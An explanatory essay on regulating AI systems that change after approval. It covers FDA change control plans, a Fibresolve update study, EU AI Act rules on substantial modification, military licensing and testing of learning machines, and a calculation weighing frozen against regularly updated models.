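A regulator usually makes a single decision about a single version of a system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. The FDA generally requires a further application before the maker changes it. A company that retrained a classifier every month might have to apply twelve times a year.

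Some regulators let a maker describe future changes in its first application. If the regulator approves the changes, the maker can carry them out later without asking again.

### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA proposed this arrangement in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The FDA calls the maker's document a predetermined change control plan, and it issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts that a plan should have. They are shown here with invented entries for the pneumonia classifier.

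| Part of the plan | What the maker describes | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes it intends to make | Retrain every three months on X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change | Test on new cases; release only if sensitivity and specificity stay above their floors |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Fewer missed cases on new X-ray machines; possibly more false alarms |

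*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgical society, adds that the protocol must include predefined acceptance criteria. Otherwise a maker could look at the results before deciding what counts as good enough.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After authorisation, a change that follows the plan needs no new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. The maker may still have to revise the label or notify users.

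*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. To make the classifier detect tuberculosis as well as pneumonia, its maker would have to apply again. The FDA's guidance covers when a change still needs a new application and provides a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

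### One device's first update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors use CT scans to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe an update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

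Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a deep breath). Version 2 then combines the outputs of the two networks. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1. The engineers trained version 2 offline and froze it before testing, so this is not online learning. The change goes further than ordinary retraining, because version 2 has new inputs and a new type of network.

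The plan and its protocol set these conditions:

- Version 2 had to meet the same floors as version 1, with sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.
- Neither measure could be more than 10 percentage points worse than in version 1, in a test with a 5% error rate.
- No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data.
- The maker had to compare the two versions in subgroups of patients.

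The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

The confidence intervals extended no lower than a loss of 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 points in specificity, so version 2 passed easily. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. These two negative flips among 222 correct answers give a rate of 0.9%.

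If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the update did little harm and weak evidence that it helped. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvements as modest.

The 10-point margin is generous. A version with 31% sensitivity would find about 26 of the 83 patients with IPF, whereas version 1 found 34. The margin hardly matters for specificity, because the 80% floor is stricter.

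The margin comes from the lower bound of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity, that bound was as low as 31.0% partly because the original study included only 83 patients with IPF. With four times as many, the bound would have been about 36%, and the same rule would have given a margin of about five points. A maker that ran a small first study would therefore get a looser tolerance for later updates. The margin would be better based on how much harm patients can accept.

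A single margin also works poorly for some subgroups. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases, so a loss of ten percentage points would reduce detection to 1.8%.

Testing both versions on the same 300 patients makes the comparison fair, but researchers collected those cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test cannot show how version 2 performs with newer scanners or other drift. Reusing the same patients for versions 3 and 4 would also give the developers more opportunities to fit the system to those cases.

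Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe change control plans as comparing each update with the version that the FDA originally authorised, but they describe Fibresolve's subgroup check as a comparison with the prior version. The two comparisons are the same for version 2 but differ from version 3 onwards, and comparing each version only with its predecessor would allow creep.

### How common the plans are

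*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right and the 794 devices included these 168, only 15 of the other 626 would have had a plan. It is more likely that the researchers selected devices or identified plans differently. On either count, more than four in five devices had no plan.

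Even when a plan exists, doctors may not be able to find out what it allows. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the 43 plans had a public list of modifications and 83% a public protocol. Only 72% had public information on all the elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for, including an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Among the devices with a notification plan, 30% relied on writing to users directly and 70% on changes to the label or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss.

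Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suggest that unidentified barriers discourage makers. Some makers may instead have no changes planned. The FDA has refused a petition to exempt software that helps detect disease on medical images from its usual review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets the refusal as support for change control plans. The FDA also intends to finalise similar guidance for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

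The available evidence suggests that makers use these plans to release new frozen versions rather than for online learning. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change during use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, still describes marketed devices as generally locked and adds that even a change within an authorised plan requires controlled validation. Any device that learned online would therefore be an exception. Agents built on language models are further from approval, since by June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

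### Substantial modification in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

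The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. Article 43(4) applies this exemption to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, so the Act doesn't rule out online learning. But the provider has to describe the changes and their effect on performance before learning starts, which is difficult if the system will learn from data that nobody has seen yet.

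The Act also doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. If the classifier's maker wrote, "We will retrain the system to improve it," the description would cover almost any update and make the exemption meaningless. A more useful description would state the source of the training data, the sensitivity floor and the patients it applies to. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model for such a description. It also cites 2023 principles from US, Canadian and British regulators, under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable.

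Medical devices also have to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. Instead, independent assessors called notified bodies oversee changes, together with the maker's own quality management system. A maker might therefore have to discuss a planned change with a notified body even if the change needs no new assessment under the AI Act.

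For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 of the AI Act also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. Suppose the pneumonia classifier misses pneumonia in many patients over 75. If doctors order further tests mainly for flagged patients, they will confirm fewer cases in that age group. The next round of training data will then make pneumonia look rarer among older patients than it is. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients would help break the loop.

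A 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, July 2026). Assessors therefore have little experience applying the exemption, and early decisions may largely determine how much detail it requires.

### A licence to learn

For aircraft, the 2016 report for the Federal Aviation Administration proposed requirements for controllers that learn in flight, but it did not change policy. It is also ten years old, so it does not show what aviation authorities allow today.

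In the same year, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, suggested that the military should license learning machines much as governments license drivers. A driver's licence shows that an authority has enough evidence to let someone drive certain vehicles, such as cars but not buses, for certain purposes, even though that person may still crash. A machine's licence would likewise specify its missions, its operating conditions and how people may use it.

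The authority could extend the licence as evidence accumulated. Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and has trouble with wind. Its first licence might cover only light winds over flat ground. Later licences could add stronger winds or terrain with obstacles, but not both together. The drone would get a licence for general use only after further testing.

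Engineers would judge a learning machine's behaviour using what Tate and colleagues call normative oracles. Each consists of a standard of good behaviour, a method for comparing the machine's behaviour with that standard, and a score. Engineers can build an oracle without working out the best action. For example, an oracle can easily detect that a vehicle is stuck, even though choosing a route across rough ground is hard. Engineers can therefore score a machine even when it learns a solution they had not considered.

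Engineers can also build an oracle into the machine so that it corrects its own mistakes, but they then need a new test for the correction. Tate and colleagues cite a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software, in which a check for misaligned data packets had become part of the routine that repaired them. Nobody set a standard for the repair routine or monitored it during testing, so developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

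After a machine learns in service, testers would rerun earlier tests and license the new configuration. This could happen on a schedule or after particular events. The new licence might cover more or fewer missions than the old one. If it covered fewer, the operator might be able to reset the machine to the state in which it entered service. A growing mismatch between the machine's decisions and the oracles could also trigger a recall.

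The comparison with drivers is imperfect because a machine needs a much broader test. Examiners can give people a short road test because those who pass usually share many other abilities, such as recognising a child in unfamiliar clothes, but a machine can pass the same test without those abilities. Machines that learn separately also diverge, so if 100 drones each learn from their own flights, the authority may soon have 100 configurations to license.

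Tate and colleagues recognised that their proposal was ahead of the available methods, and judged that testing had not yet advanced enough to support putting learning systems into service. Two years later, in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) gave a reason why rerunning tests is not enough. Testers normally judge a system as it is today, but for a learning system they also need to predict how effective it will be after it changes. A licence for the next year depends on that prediction, even if the machine passes every test today.

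### The Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies some of these ideas to current military testing but does not impose new rules. It calls online learning "dynamic learning" and describes the resulting difficulties as not yet widespread.

One of its examples is a self-driving vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This may keep the vehicle out of the branches but also off a brown dirt road it needs to use. Someone would first have to notice the change, which may be barely perceptible. Testers would then have to find out whether it was appropriate and how it affected missions on other brown ground.

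The guidebook says that test results for systems that keep learning describe them only at the time of the test. It warns that a machine that spends most of its time in ordinary situations may forget its training for rare but important ones. It recommends continuing to test after the military accepts a system, using data from operations, realistic exercises and red teams, which try to make the system fail.

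The guidebook cites Directive 3000.09, which is binding policy for autonomous weapons. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change must undergo suitable verification, validation and testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state needs additional tests, as directed by the Pentagon's head of operational testing. The guidebook recommends the same principles for autonomous systems that are not weapons.

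If every learned adjustment counted as a change, this rule would in practice prohibit online learning. The networks on NASA's F-15 adjusted their weights 80 times a second, and nobody could test the aircraft after each adjustment. With a certified region for the safety features, engineers would need further tests only when the system left that region. A 2023 political declaration on military AI is similarly broad, calling for processes such as monitoring to ensure that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features. The guidebook reports that 58 countries have endorsed the declaration. Russia and China have not endorsed it.

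The guidebook's advice on testing AI models is the closest it comes to a learning tolerance. It tells teams to document their tolerance for risk and specify acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment, but it does not explain how to choose those ranges.

The guidebook also describes task-based certification, in which a system earns approval for one task at a time, much as human operators do during training. This resembles the licences Tate and colleagues proposed, but the guidebook does not list it among the methods that address dynamic learning. A task certificate for a system that might later forget how to do the task would need an expiry date or a condition for re-testing.

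### What the rules keep fixed

All these approaches allow some change, but they keep different things fixed.

| Approach | What stays fixed | What can change | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The authorised types of change and the procedure for testing them | The model, at each release | Devices on the market are generally locked |
| EU AI Act | The intended purpose and the range of changes described in advance | The system, within that range | The exemption covers it, but no detailed standard exists |
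| Aircraft software assurance, as assessed in 2016 | The verified version | Nothing without further verification | Existing methods were insufficient |
| Licence proposed by Tate and colleagues | The missions, the conditions and the standard of behaviour | What the machine has learned, followed by re-licensing | Allowed in principle |
| Pentagon directive and guidebook | Critical safety features and an acceptable range of behaviour | The system, followed by suitable testing | Anticipated, with testing throughout its life |

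Fixing the version makes compliance easy to check, because an inspector can compare the software in use with the approved copy. Fixing the procedure requires more trust, since the inspector has to confirm that the maker followed it for every release. Fixing a range of behaviour lets the system change most freely, but someone has to keep measuring whether it stays within the range.

A regulator can combine these approaches. Fibresolve's plan fixes a procedure and limits behaviour, and each release stays frozen until the next. The plan includes many parts of a learning tolerance. It would include more if it also limited the probability of approving even one bad version across all updates, instead of allowing each test a 5% error rate.

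### Should deployed models stay frozen?

The main argument for freezing a model is that evidence about it remains relevant. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. With a frozen version, every hospital can use the same software, and investigators can reproduce a mistake months later. Attackers cannot poison a model that has stopped learning. Engineers can also keep relying on a proof that the system is safe. Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to a formally verified system may invalidate the proof.

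The argument against freezing a model is that it can get worse as its surroundings change. *AEGIS* argues that current rules provide no systematic response when this happens to a medical device. Gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture it. The surgical white paper also warns that repeated regulatory applications could create bottlenecks that delay useful improvements for patients. The guidebook adds that in war, an enemy may learn to exploit a system that always responds in the same way.

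Better monitoring would answer part of this objection without letting devices keep learning. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Congress has also told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after they reach the market. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want such powers and others consider the existing ones sufficient. But monitoring can only show that a frozen model's performance has declined, and someone then has to repair the model, replace it or stop using it.

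Which policy does less harm depends on how fast conditions change and how often a bad update gets through. Suppose the pneumonia classifier is used on 100 patients with pneumonia a month, and drift raises its miss rate by 0.25 percentage points each month after training. Over a year, drift would cause a frozen version to miss about 19.5 more patients.

If the maker instead released a new version every three months and each good one fully corrected the drift, drift would cause only 6 extra misses a year. Suppose each of the year's three updates has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a faulty one misses six more patients in every 100 until it is replaced three months later. Faulty updates would then add an expected 3 × 0.05 × 6 × 3, or 2.7, misses a year. The total is 8.7, less than half the number expected with a frozen system.

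With no drift, however, updating would cause 2.7 extra misses and freezing would cause none. The two policies do equal harm when

78d = 24d + 2.7

where d is the monthly rise in the miss rate in percentage points. This gives d = 0.05, so on these assumptions freezing is better only if drift is slower than that. A higher chance of faulty updates would shift the balance towards freezing, and faster detection of faults would shift it towards updating.

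This calculation counts every missed patient equally, so it is unsuitable for rare disasters. If a faulty update could make a weapon attack the wrong target, even a small chance of that might outweigh a steady loss of accuracy. The case for freezing such a system is then much stronger, provided that people monitor it and can withdraw it when conditions change.

Freezing each released version still allows learning between releases. A hospital can use a frozen version while the maker trains and tests its successor, as with Fibresolve, so the evidence stays relevant to the version in use. Online learning therefore has to offer something that regular releases cannot. For most medical software, it would probably cut the delay before an improvement from months to weeks, and a faster release procedure could achieve much of that reduction. A damaged aircraft may need to adapt within seconds, which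 is too fast for any release procedure.
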